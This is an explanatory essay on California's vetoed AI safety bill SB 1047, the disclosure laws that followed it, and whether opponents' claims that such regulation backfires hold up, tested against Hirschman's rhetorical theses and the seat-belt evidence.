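# Claims that AI safety regulation backfires: California's SB 1047 and the laws that followed

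## What was SB 1047, and which AI safety laws followed it?

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill to regulate the most powerful AI models. The state legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Its author, state senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco, wanted companies that train such models to take reasonable care to keep them from causing, or helping someone else cause, a catastrophe such as a biological attack or the crippling of a power grid.

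Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, as did several trade associations, some well-known AI researchers and some of California's members of Congress. Some of their objections were about cost and red tape. Others were that the bill would defeat its own purpose by handing the market to the largest companies, driving development out of California and weakening the freely available models that safety researchers use. The bill was vetoed, so nobody could observe its effects. Milder laws passed later in California and other states, and together with older European rules they provide most of the available evidence on whether AI safety regulation backfires.

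### Computation, weights and fine-tuning

The models in dispute are general-purpose systems like the ones behind ChatGPT. A developer trains such a model by adjusting an enormous set of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model's outputs fit a vast body of text and other data. The total number of arithmetic operations this takes is the model's training computation, or "compute". Lawmakers like compute as a measure because models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable, and because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model yet to test. A frontier model is a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time. A law usually identifies frontier models by a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which its duties apply.

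The threshold in SB 1047 was 10^26 operations. The smallest data centre that counted as a "computing cluster" under the bill could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second, and would need about twelve days at that speed to reach the threshold. No model had reached it when the argument began, so both sides were arguing about the next generation of models. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing that June, put the most advanced models of the day at roughly a tenth of the threshold.

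Some developers keep a model's weights on their own servers and sell access, while others publish the weights, which makes the model open-weight. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall the copies. A common way to modify a model is fine-tuning, which is further training on additional data to improve how it does a particular job or change its behavior. A derivative is a model made by copying, modifying or further training an existing one.

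Fine-tuning gave the bill's drafters trouble because it is so cheap. The Assembly committee cited leaked specifications, which it warned might not be reliable, saying that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). It compared this with OpenAI's guidance that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. GPT-4's training would thus have used about 65 million times as many tokens. An outsider with a modest budget might therefore turn a safe model into an unsafe one, so any law that holds developers responsible for their models has to specify who is responsible when someone else fine-tunes them.

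### What the final text required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the version that both houses passed, placed its main duties on developers of "covered models". A new model was covered if its training took more than 10^26 operations and that computation cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. A model made by fine-tuning a covered model was also covered if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million, so a company that spent $9 million fine-tuning someone else's model had no duties as a developer. From 2027 a state body, the Government Operations Agency, could change the compute thresholds but not the dollar thresholds, which rose only with inflation.

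The harms in view were large. The bill called them "critical harms" and listed four kinds:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model carried out or gave precise instructions for;
- harm on the same scale from a model acting with limited human oversight, where a human who did the same would be committing a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence;
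- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The bill did not count harm from information an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. It also did not cover deepfakes, biased hiring software or lost jobs.

The bill required a developer to protect a covered model against theft and tampering before training it, including by well-resourced attackers such as those working for governments. The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol setting out how it would test the model, what safeguards it would use and under what conditions it would shut the model down. It had to publish a redacted copy and give the state Attorney General the full one on request. Before putting the model to use, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable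 risk remained, the developer could not release the model or use it internally for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance.

The bill would have held developers to a standard of "reasonable care", a phrase from negligence law that means the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation. It listed four factors for a court to weigh, none of them conclusive: the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how it compared with the protocols of developers of similar models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risks. Because one factor was a comparison with competitors, the standard would have changed as industry practice changed.

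The bill required developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2026 and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. The state's binding rules for auditors were not due until a year after the first audits. A senior officer had to sign a yearly statement of compliance. Developers had to report safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights, to the Attorney General within 72 hours. Companies that ran large computing clusters had to identify any customer who rented enough computation to train a covered model.

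Developers also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". In the final text, this meant stopping the training of a covered model and the operation of all copies and derivatives under the developer's control, so it did not cover copies that other people had downloaded.

The rules on derivatives were untidily drafted. Read literally, the definition covered a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. A copy that someone had altered for less was not a derivative unless they had also combined it with other software. The original developer might still have been held responsible for harm done with such a copy if a court found that the original model had "materially enabled" the harm.

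SB 1047 would have protected employees, contractors and unpaid advisers from retaliation for reporting concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner. The protection would have included warnings about models too small to fall under the bill's other rules, and about dangers that involved no violation of the law.

The Attorney General was responsible for enforcement and could sue for damages, court orders and civil penalties. A penalty could be up to 10 percent of the cost of the computation used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30 percent for later ones. For the cheapest covered model, those limits were $10 million and $30 million. These penalties applied only if a violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or had posed an imminent threat to public safety. Developers could not use contracts to shift the liability to customers.

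The bill would also have set up a consortium to design CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster for researchers and startups that could not otherwise afford the computation they needed. The cluster would preferably be housed at the University of California. The plan depended on the legislature funding it in a later budget.

### From introduction to veto

The main dates come from the official bill history, as FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* reproduces it:

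- **7 February 2024:** Wiener introduces the bill.
- **21 May:** the Senate passes it, 32–1.
- **20 June:** the Assembly prints a version with the privacy committee's amendments.
- **15 August:** the Assembly's appropriations committee approves the bill, 11–3, on condition of large amendments, which appear in print on 19 August.
- **28 August:** the Assembly passes it, 48–16.
- **29 August:** the Senate accepts the Assembly's changes, 30–9.
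- **29 September:** Newsom vetoes it.

Press releases from Senator Scott Wiener's office gave slightly different counts for the last two votes, 49–15 and 29–9.

The legislature amended the bill ten times between introduction and final passage. Many of the objections people still raise are about provisions it had removed by the end of August.

The 20 March version was by far the harshest of those that drew wide comment. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) describes it in detail. This version had no $100 million floor. It covered any model above 10^26 operations and any model that could be expected to perform about as well on common benchmarks, so it might have applied to a small company with an efficient method. Before training a model, a developer would have had to determine whether it could rule out dangerous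 capabilities and certify the answer under penalty of perjury. If it could not rule them out, it would have needed what the committee called a "kill switch". A new office, the Frontier Model Division, would have overseen the scheme, and courts could have ordered a developer to delete a model. Developers and cloud companies would also have had to publish uniform prices.

By early June, amendments had removed the benchmark clause and added the $100 million floor. The privacy committee then dropped the advance determination, by then called a "limited duty exemption", after the California Chamber of Commerce pointed out that a developer could hardly certify what a model was unable to do before the model existed. Without the exemption, every covered model was subject to the full set of duties. The committee also narrowed the shutdown duty to exclude derivatives outside the developer's control,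 and it made outside audits, previously optional, mandatory from 2028. The final text moved that date up to 2026.

The August amendments did most of the softening. Nathan Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's three sponsoring organisations, and his list of the changes is a partisan's, though it agrees with the final text on the points that matter here. As Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, sets them out, the changes included these:

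- The standard fell from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". Critics had read the older phrase as a demand that developers guarantee the behaviour of systems nobody can fully predict.
- Civil penalties now required actual harm or an imminent threat. Under earlier drafts the state could have sought them for a breach that hurt no one.
- The penalty of perjury went, and with it any new criminal liability.
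- The Frontier Model Division went too. Its most important tasks passed to the existing Government Operations Agency, under a nine-member board.
- The $10 million floor for fine-tuning came in, chiefly to reassure people who build on open-weight models.
- Developers had to record specific tests before release, where earlier drafts had made them specify the tests before training.
- The duty to publish uniform prices disappeared, as did the express mention of deletion and shutdown as court remedies.

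In exchange, developers had to publish their protocols and audit reports, which they would previously have sent only to the new division. Some supporters of strict rules thought this was a bad trade. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024), a survey of the debate for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, reports complaints that the compromise had weakened the bill. But Anthropic, an AI company that the bill would have regulated, gave it measured support after getting some of the amendments it had asked for.

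Some objections to SB 1047 apply only to an earlier version of the bill. By 19 August, lawmakers had replaced the text that contained the perjury charges and the Frontier Model Division. The bill that reached the governor still included the shutdown duty, the audits and the compute threshold, so complaints about those do apply to it. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, singled out the threshold, objecting that the bill went by a model's size and cost and ignored how people would use it.

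### The laws that came after

On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed a second Wiener bill, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's briefing, calls SB 1047 the stricter version of SB 53. That is fair, but the two also differ in kind, because SB 1047 would have made developers answerable for how safe their models were, while SB 53 requires them to disclose what they are doing about safety.

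SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and reserves its heavier duties for developers that also have annual revenues above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a transparency report with each new model. A developer that exceeds the compute threshold but not the revenue threshold only has to publish a simpler report. In its analysis of the bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged that the bill set no particular standards and only required developers to explain whether and how they dealt with the risks.

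Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Large developers must also send that office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The law protects whistleblowers and revives the plan for CalCompute. BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, gives the maximum civil penalty as $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, another law firm's summary, notes that the law omits the kill switch and third-party audits included in earlier proposals.

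| | SB 1047 (vetoed September 2024) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million of training computation; for fine-tuning, at least 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million | More than 10^26 operations; heavier duties only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Liability | Duty of reasonable care to prevent critical harms; damages, and penalties of up to 10 or 30 percent of the cost of training computation | No duty of care of its own; penalties of up to $1 million for failing to publish, report or keep to the developer's own framework |
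| Audits | Independent audit every year from 2026 | None required |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down all copies it controls | No requirement |

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and it creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect at the start of 2027. Illinois followed with its own frontier AI law in 2026.

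In the same year, California returned to auditing, which SB 53 had left out, and passed two more laws. SB 813 began in 2025 as a proposal for the state to approve private bodies that would certify AI models as safe, and to give developers of certified models some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 began as a proposal to require AI auditors to enrol with the state and meet standards of independence.

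The debate also draws on two European laws. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose and puts extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed the use of personal data in the EU since May 2018, long enough for economists to measure its effects on large and small companies.

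## What is a perversity claim, and how can one be tested?

A perversity claim is the claim that a measure will worsen the problem it is meant to solve. It goes further than a complaint about cost or red tape, because anyone who believes it has to oppose the measure even if they care only about solving that problem. Some opponents of SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophes, made a perversity claim when they said it would make catastrophes more likely.

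The economist Albert Hirschman named the argument. In the mid-1980s, partly in reply to conservative attacks on the American welfare state, he began collecting the arguments that opponents of reform had used since the French Revolution, and he found that three kept recurring. He described them in *The Rhetoric of Reaction: Perversity, Futility, Jeopardy* (1991).

### Hirschman's three theses

The English Poor Laws, which gave public relief to the poor and from 1795 also topped up low wages, drew perversity claims for well over a century. *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (Hirschman 1988), a lecture drawn from his draft of the book, follows the complaint from Daniel Defoe to Thomas Malthus and Alexis de Tocqueville. They said that relief rewarded idleness and so produced the poverty it was meant to relieve. In 1833 the writer Edward Bulwer-Lytton called the laws the "arch-creator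 of distress". Parliament acted on the argument the next year by confining relief to workhouses and making them harsh enough to deter people from seeking it. The workhouses appalled so many people, including Charles Dickens, that the perversity argument against welfare lost respectability for a long time.

A critic who makes a futility claim argues that a measure will make no real difference to the problem. *A New Book by Albert Hirschman* (Dunn, 1991), a review of the book, gives the example of late nineteenth-century Italian social scientists who wanted to belittle the coming of democracy to their country. They held that egalitarian changes to political institutions never alter who gives orders and who obeys, so it hardly mattered who had the vote. A futility claim is incompatible with a perversity claim, since a measure cannot both change nothing and make matters worse, and Hirschman observed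 that the two usually come from different critics.

A jeopardy claim is the claim that a measure will damage something else people value, such as liberty or economic growth. Friedrich Hayek made one in *The Road to Serfdom*, which Hirschman reduces to four steps: people can agree on only a few common tasks; democratic government depends on agreement; it can therefore work only while the state keeps to those tasks; and a state that takes on many more will have to use coercion, destroying both liberty and democracy. Hayek could make this argument without denying that a larger state might relieve some poverty.

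Hirschman thought perversity the most popular of the three. It lets a critic fully endorse a popular goal and then argue that the proposal would set it back. A critic who makes a jeopardy claim has to persuade an audience to weigh unlike things against each other, such as safety and growth.

### How often do reforms backfire?

Hirschman granted that perverse effects "do show up here and there". In the lecture he put forward two propositions "of equal weight", that opponents of reform appeal to perverse effects all the time and that such effects are unlikely to occur nearly as often as the opponents allege. Economists can derive a perverse effect from supply and demand in a few lines. If a government caps the price of bread, bakers may divert flour to other uses and sell some loaves on the black market, and the average price may rise. The reasoning shows that this could happen, but Hirschman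 complained that people then argue as though it had to.

He gave several reasons for expecting perversity to be rare. Some unintended consequences are welcome. Some measures have hardly any unintended consequences, since people are unlikely, for example, to blind themselves to qualify for a disability benefit. Where people's reactions do reduce a measure's benefit, he thought that typically "some positive margin survives". Drivers who wear seat belts may pay less attention and cause some extra accidents, but he thought it quite unlikely that total deaths would rise. He also pointed out that governments make policy in small, repeated steps, which gives them a chance to notice a perverse tendency and correct it.

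That last reason is weaker for frontier AI than for welfare. A government that pays unemployment benefit can watch how claimants respond and adjust the rules. A government that regulates to prevent rare catastrophes gets much less feedback, because it would expect a year without a catastrophe whether the law had raised the risk a little or lowered it.

Hirschman once investigated a perversity claim himself. Colombia's Law 200 of 1936 tried to turn tenant farmers into owners, and most local accounts held that landlords had responded by evicting their tenants, leaving them landless. After studying the historical record, he concluded that critics had defamed the law and that it had done a fair amount of good. But one case he chose himself is little evidence of how often reforms backfire, and his argument that they rarely do relies on plausibility and a handful of examples. He did not count what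 share of attempted reforms had backfired.

His advice about particular claims is on firmer ground. In a later essay for The American Prospect, he recalled a proposal to collect child support by withholding it from absent fathers' wages. Someone circulated a memorandum listing every way it might misfire: men might press women to have abortions, take jobs off the books, or move to another state under a new name. All of these were possible. But imagining such reactions, Hirschman wrote, says "very little about their likely incidence". He wanted reformers to take the list seriously and then ask how many fathers would actually do these things. (Reformers had stock arguments of their own, he thought, and he devoted a chapter to those.)

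### Sunstein's restatement

In *The rhetoric of reaction redux*, Sunstein (2022) turned the three theses into research questions. Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor, is best known for promoting "nudges", light interventions such as reminders and default settings that leave people free to choose otherwise. Although he was defending nudges against critics, he reported that studies had found some that do nothing, some that damage other values and a few that backfire.

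In one of the perversity claims he discusses, a policy backfires without anyone behaving badly. The legal scholars Ryan Bubb and Richard Pildes argued that automatically enrolling workers in pension plans can reduce total saving. More workers join, but the plan starts them at a low contribution rate, often 3 percent of pay, and many who would have chosen a higher rate stay at the low one. Whether total saving falls depends on how many people join who would otherwise have saved nothing and on how much less the others save, both of which researchers can measure.

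Sunstein also warned against calling a measure futile just because the problem is huge. Smoking kills about 480,000 Americans a year. A campaign that prevented 1,000 of those deaths would barely change the total, but it would be worth $10 billion at the $10 million he assigns to each life saved.

Sunstein added an "argument from distraction" to Hirschman's list, which holds that a modest reform uses up the attention and support that a much better one needs. The behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein had made this case against nudges, saying that they draw support away from taxes and mandates. Sunstein replied that the modest reform may instead prepare the way for the stronger one, and that nobody can observe what would have happened without it. A critic could say that California's disclosure law, SB 53, took the place of something like SB 1047. The state's return to auditing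 in 2026 fits Sunstein's reply better, though nobody knows what legislators would have done if SB 53 had failed.

His most useful point for testing, made in a footnote, is that perversity and jeopardy tend to merge once people describe a measure's aim broadly enough. If a nudge gets people to eat less but leaves them thinner and sadder, that is jeopardy if the aim was only to make them eat less, because the nudge worked but damaged something else they value, and perversity if the aim was to make them better off. Even Hirschman's own classifications are open to dispute. He classed Edmund Burke's attack on the French Revolution as a perversity claim, but Dunn objects that Burke was mainly warning that democratic reconstruction would destroy civil rights people already had, which is jeopardy.

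The argument over SB 1047 has the same ambiguity. Suppose a critic says that a safety law would leave a few large companies in control of the market. This is a jeopardy claim, because the harm is to competition. To make it a perversity claim about catastrophic risk, the critic must also show that a concentrated market makes catastrophes more likely. If the critic instead takes the law's aim to be "a good future with AI", almost any bad effect of the law can be called perverse.

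### What happened with car safety rules

Economists have argued for half a century about whether safety devices in cars make people drive worse. In the mid to late 1960s, the US government made several such devices compulsory. *Regulation* (2023), a chapter from the Fraser Institute, a free-market think tank, lists among them seat belts for all occupants, energy-absorbing steering columns, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been about 20 percent higher without such devices.

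In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman published a study that tested whether car safety rules had reduced deaths. He estimated what the death rate would have been without the rules, compared it with the actual rate, and found no benefit. Fewer people were dying inside cars, but more pedestrians and motorcyclists were dying, and the two changes roughly cancelled out. He argued that drivers who are less likely to die in a crash have less reason to avoid one, and so drive faster or less carefully. Economists now call this the Peltzman effect.

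Peltzman concluded that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate", which, as Sunstein notes, is a finding of futility. The offset, meaning the part of a measure's benefit that people's reactions cancel, was about 100 percent in Peltzman's study. A finding of perversity would have required an offset above 100 percent, with total deaths rising. The result also depends on whose deaths are counted. On Peltzman's figures, the rules reduced deaths among people in cars, increased them among pedestrians and had no effect on the total for all road users.

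Peltzman's estimates have not held up well. Critics rebuilt his equations and reported, in *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study*, that they were unstable and left out important factors. Peltzman later called the paper "a primitive piece of work" in *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, an interview with *Chicago Booth Review*. He still believed that drivers respond to safety devices, and said the remaining dispute was over how much.

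Later researchers had better data, because American states began requiring people to wear seat belts at different times, starting in the 1980s. Researchers could therefore compare states that had a law with states that did not yet have one. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, found that wearing belts reduced total deaths, although by much less than the federal road safety agency had assumed. They found no significant support for the idea that belted drivers take more risks. Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated the analysis with 22 more years of data. Where police could stop a driver simply for not wearing a belt, the laws were associated with 5 to 9 percent fewer deaths among people in vehicles. If belted drivers had become more reckless, deaths among pedestrians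 and cyclists should have risen. They did in only a few versions of the analysis. These studies do not quite refute Peltzman on the rules of the 1960s, because he studied devices that manufacturers had to install, while these researchers studied laws about using them.

Maheshri and Winston (2026) think the offset is large enough to matter. *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* points out that studies based on crash tests and police reports find that seat belts cut deaths by 40 to 60 percent, while studies of whole states or countries find a reduction nearer 10 percent. Part of the gap arises because careful drivers are more likely to wear belts and would have had fewer fatal crashes anyway, but Maheshri and Winston believe the Peltzman effect, in the form of more reckless driving, also contributes. They cite their earlier work, in which riskier driving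 appeared to cancel the benefit of early airbags and antilock brakes. On the evidence so far, drivers' reactions reduce the benefit of most safety measures and perhaps cancel it for a few, but seat belt laws have saved lives on balance.

### When an offset becomes perverse

An AI safety law is perverse only if it does more to hinder its own aim than to advance it. If it hinders that aim but still advances it on balance, the harm is a partial offset. The following example illustrates the difference with invented numbers, which are not estimates for any real law.

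Suppose a state regulates AI developers, and the law cuts the risk of catastrophe from those who stay by 10 percent. Others move somewhere with no such law and become 1.5 times as risky as before, perhaps because their new neighbours care less about safety. The total amount of AI development stays the same, and all of it was equally risky before the law.

Let *s* be the share of development that leaves, *d* the proportional cut in risk among those who stay, and *k* the number by which leaving multiplies a developer's risk. If total risk before the law is 1, total risk afterwards is

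(1 − s)(1 − d) + sk

Compared with the starting point, the developers who stay have reduced the total by (1 − s)d, and those who left have increased it by s(k − 1). The law breaks even when the two are equal:

s(k − 1) = (1 − s)d

Solving for *s* gives d / (d + k − 1). With *d* at 0.1 and *k* at 1.5, that is 0.1 / 0.6, or one sixth, so the law is perverse only if more than a sixth of all development leaves.

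| Share of development that leaves | Change in total risk | Part of the intended benefit lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 percent lower | None |
| 5 percent | 7 percent lower | 30 percent |
| 10 percent | 4 percent lower | 60 percent |
| One sixth | No change | 100 percent |
| 25 percent | 5 percent higher | 150 percent |

If a tenth of development leaves, the law loses more than half its benefit but still reduces catastrophic risk. Evidence that developers were leaving would therefore not be enough to show that the law had backfired.

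The share of development that has to leave before the law becomes perverse depends heavily on *k*. If developers who leave become only 1.2 times as risky, that share is a third. If they become three times as risky, it is just under 5 percent. If their risk doesn't change, so that *k* is 1, the law can't be perverse, and it is futile only if everyone leaves.

Whether a law backfires also depends on how much good it does. With *k* at 1.5, a law that cut risk by 30 percent among the companies that stay could drive away more than a third of development before it raised total risk. If it cut their risk by only 1 percent, the limit would be about 2 percent. Departures can therefore outweigh a weak law's benefit more easily, although a weak law also gives companies less reason to leave.

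The least realistic assumption is that all development is equally risky. *s* should be a share of the risk, and a few companies may account for most of it. With six equally dangerous developers, one departure would bring this law to its break-even point. If the developers differ, the departure of the most reckless one could be enough to take the law past that point. But the formula also ignores any good the law does elsewhere, for instance if other states copy it.

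The same calculation applies to reactions other than leaving the state. Development might shift from careful companies to careless ones within the state, or safety researchers might lose access to the models they study. In each case, anyone testing the claim has to know how much activity the law shifts and how much more dangerous that activity becomes.

### The evidence a tester needs

Anyone testing a perversity claim first has to settle what the measure is for, and the safest place to look is its text. SB 1047 defined the critical harms it was supposed to prevent, so a perversity claim about the bill should be that it would make those harms more likely. Settling the aim first stops either side from changing it once results come in.

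Next comes the causal chain, with no step left out. For the claim that a law drives risk elsewhere, it might run like this:

1. The law raises the cost of developing models in the state.
2. Some developers would rather leave than pay, and can escape the law by leaving.
3. They go somewhere with weaker rules.
4. They take fewer precautions there than they would have taken at home without the law.
5. The extra risk reaches the people whom the law protects.

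The claim fails if any one of these steps fails. The fourth is easy to overlook, but it fails if a developer moves to a place with weak rules and keeps its old practices.

The next task is to estimate the size of each step. If developers responsible for a fifth of all development threaten to leave, but only a quarter of that development actually leaves, then *s* is 5 percent. That is well below the one-sixth that could leave before the hypothetical law backfired. Someone who took the threats at face value would put *s* at 20 percent and conclude that the law was perverse.

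Finally, a tester needs a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the measure, or with it if it was vetoed. Maheshri and Winston's main complaint about crash studies is that they lack one, because police reports leave out the belted drivers who never crashed. Similarly, a list of AI companies that left California after a law passed would not show how many were leaving anyway, for lower taxes or cheaper offices. A tester would want to know how fast companies were leaving before the law, and whether similar companies not covered by it left at the same rate.

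SB 1047 poses this problem in reverse. Because Newsom vetoed the bill, researchers can observe only the world without it. If a harm that opponents predicted has occurred anyway, the bill did not cause it, but the bill might still have made it worse had it become law.

Anderson and colleagues could draw on 37 years of traffic deaths, but nobody has a comparable series for AI catastrophes. A tester can count departures and compliance costs but can only argue about *d* and *k*. The formula can still be used to find the break-even point. If 2 percent of development left, and the law cut risk by 10 percent among the rest, the developers who left would have to become 5.9 times as risky as before to make the law perverse. People can then discuss whether that is believable. Defenders of the law also have to justify the 10 percent, because if the law does nothing for safety among the developers who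 stay, a single departure that raises risk is enough to make it perverse.

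## Who said SB 1047 would backfire, and what exactly did they claim?

Most opponents of SB 1047 predicted that it would harm innovation, startups or California's economy. Fewer claimed that it would make AI more dangerous, usually in a sentence or two of a much longer letter. They wrote about whichever version of the bill was current at the time.

### The letters, from March to September

The technology industry objected early. On 11 March, Chamber of Progress (2024), a trade association, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the bill would "limit competition and slow innovation". Jeremy Howard, who runs the research lab Answer.AI, went further on 29 April, arguing in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (2024) that the bill "could actually reduce overall safety". He reasoned that if companies stopped publishing models, fewer outside experts could look for dangers in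 them, and that a few large companies in control of AI would be "single points of failure". Howard was commenting on the stricter spring version of the bill, which did not yet have the $100 million floor.

Andrew Ng, the founder of the Google Brain research team, wrote two letters about the bill in his newsletter. The first, *Blenders Versus Bombs* (Ng, 2024), appeared after the Senate passed the bill in May. It compared an AI model to an electric motor, which someone can build into a blender or a guided bomb. He argued that if the law held motor makers liable for bombs, they would shut down or make motors too small to be useful, so he wanted lawmakers to regulate applications of AI, not the underlying technology. The second letter, *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, addressed the early-summer version of the bill, which still had the perjury clause and the Frontier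 Model Division. Ng found that version too vague to follow. He expected companies to lobby the division's five-member board for rules that open-source projects could not afford to follow, and he wrote that the bill would "fail to make AI meaningfully safer".

A group of mostly free-market policy organisations sent the legislature a joint letter on 14 June, according to ALEC Action (2024). The copy published by the International Center for Law & Economics has ten signatories. They objected to the version of the bill then in print, which had a $100 million floor and a "limited duty exemption". In the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, they say that developers would have to guarantee in advance that nobody could misuse their models, and that compliance costs could drive companies out of California. They call the bill a "gradual legislated phasing out" of open-source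 AI near the frontier, and add that this could hold back safety research.

Also in June, Y Combinator, which invests in new startups, circulated a letter that more than 100 startups signed. Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill* quotes the letter's claim that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse". Large companies also wrote letters. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* reports that Meta expected the bill to discourage the release of open models such as its own Llama, and that Google thought it would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI.

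The heaviest criticism came in the first ten days of August, after the June amendments were published but before the August ones were. On 2 August the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which had stakes in nearly 100 AI companies, sent Wiener a fourteen-page letter that made most of the existing objections and some new ones (a16z, 2024). The firm argued that criminals could exploit a shutdown mechanism as easily as regulators could use it. It also predicted that lawyers would tell companies to list every conceivable risk in their filings, "diluting their informational value", and cited research in which financial analysts made worse decisions when companies disclosed too much.

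Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, wrote in Fortune on 6 August that a "kill switch" would "devastate the open-source community", because programmers would hesitate to build on models that someone might delete (Li, 2024, *California's well-intended AI bill will harm the U.S. ecosystem*). She expected students and academic researchers to lose access to models, and complained that the bill did nothing about bias or deepfakes. Li also had her own company, World Labs, which had raised $230 million. Fortune (2024) reported that when Newsom vetoed the bill, he proposed that she lead a group of researchers to work out new rules.

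The National Venture Capital Association wrote its *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (NVCA, 2024) on the same day as Li. The letter opens by repeating, almost word for word, the June coalition's warning of "severe unintended consequences." On 7 August Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote in a letter that the bill neglected demonstrable harms such as misinformation and discrimination (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024).

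Researchers from seven University of California campuses, and some from Stanford and the University of Southern California, also signed a statement against the bill that week. CalChamber, the state chamber of commerce, quotes them as calling the bill's benefits "questionable, unscientific, and hypothetical" and reports their warning that developers would release fewer open models for researchers to use. CalChamber's own summary of the bill was out of date, since it still listed a pre-training safety determination, which the Assembly had already dropped. On 8 August, Mozilla (2024), the maker of the Firefox browser, supported the bill's goals but asked for changes to protect open source.

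In a letter of 21 August about the amended bill, OpenAI (2024) argued that Congress should regulate frontier models and predicted that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California. It also warned that states competing with federal agencies for scarce specialists would "dilute the already limited expertise" available to guard against biological and nuclear threats. House Science Committee Democrats argued in a letter to the Assembly's speaker, Robert Rivas, that the bill would have "minimal effect" on people trying to build biological or nuclear weapons, because Californians could download a modified model that someone had published in another state.

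After the bill passed, opponents turned to the governor. By mid-September, 228 founders, investors and academics had signed the open letter *Please Veto Senate Bill 1047*, and many had added comments. Joseph Gonzalez, a Berkeley computer scientist, wrote that the bill would kill open-source models that safety researchers need. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who had also signed the June letter, said it would "freeze AI safety practices at their current state", since a company's safest defence in court would be to do what everyone else did. The AI Alliance, a group that IBM and Meta launched with more than 50 other members, had been raising concerns since May. In a statement on the possible veto, it said that startups would lose access to advanced models and depend more on proprietary ones.

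### Sorting the claims

Measured against the bill's central aim of preventing critical harms, the claims divide as follows.

| Claim | Who made it | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers will have fewer open models to study | R Street Institute coalition, Howard, Gonzalez | Perversity |
| Criminals will exploit the shutdown mechanism | a16z | Perversity |
| Companies will pad their risk disclosures until they are useless | a16z | Perversity |
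| State agencies will draw experts away from federal ones | OpenAI | Perversity |
| Companies will copy each other's safety methods and stop improving them | Chilson | Perversity |
| Malicious users will get models published elsewhere | House Science Committee Democrats | Futility |
| Rules on models cannot make AI safer, because safety depends on the application | Ng | Futility |
| Building such weapons and attacking infrastructure are already crimes | a16z | Futility |
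| Innovation, growth and America's lead in AI will suffer | Nearly all | Jeopardy |
| Academic research and teaching will suffer | Li | Jeopardy |
| Developers will leave California | R Street Institute coalition, a16z, OpenAI | Jeopardy, unless they become less careful after leaving |
| Large companies will gain at the expense of small ones | Howard, a16z, Ng | Jeopardy or perversity, depending on the argument |
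| Compliance costs too much and the wording is vague | Nearly all | Ordinary objection |
| The bill leaves out bias and deepfakes | Li, Lofgren | Ordinary objection |
| Congress should regulate frontier models instead | OpenAI | Ordinary objection |

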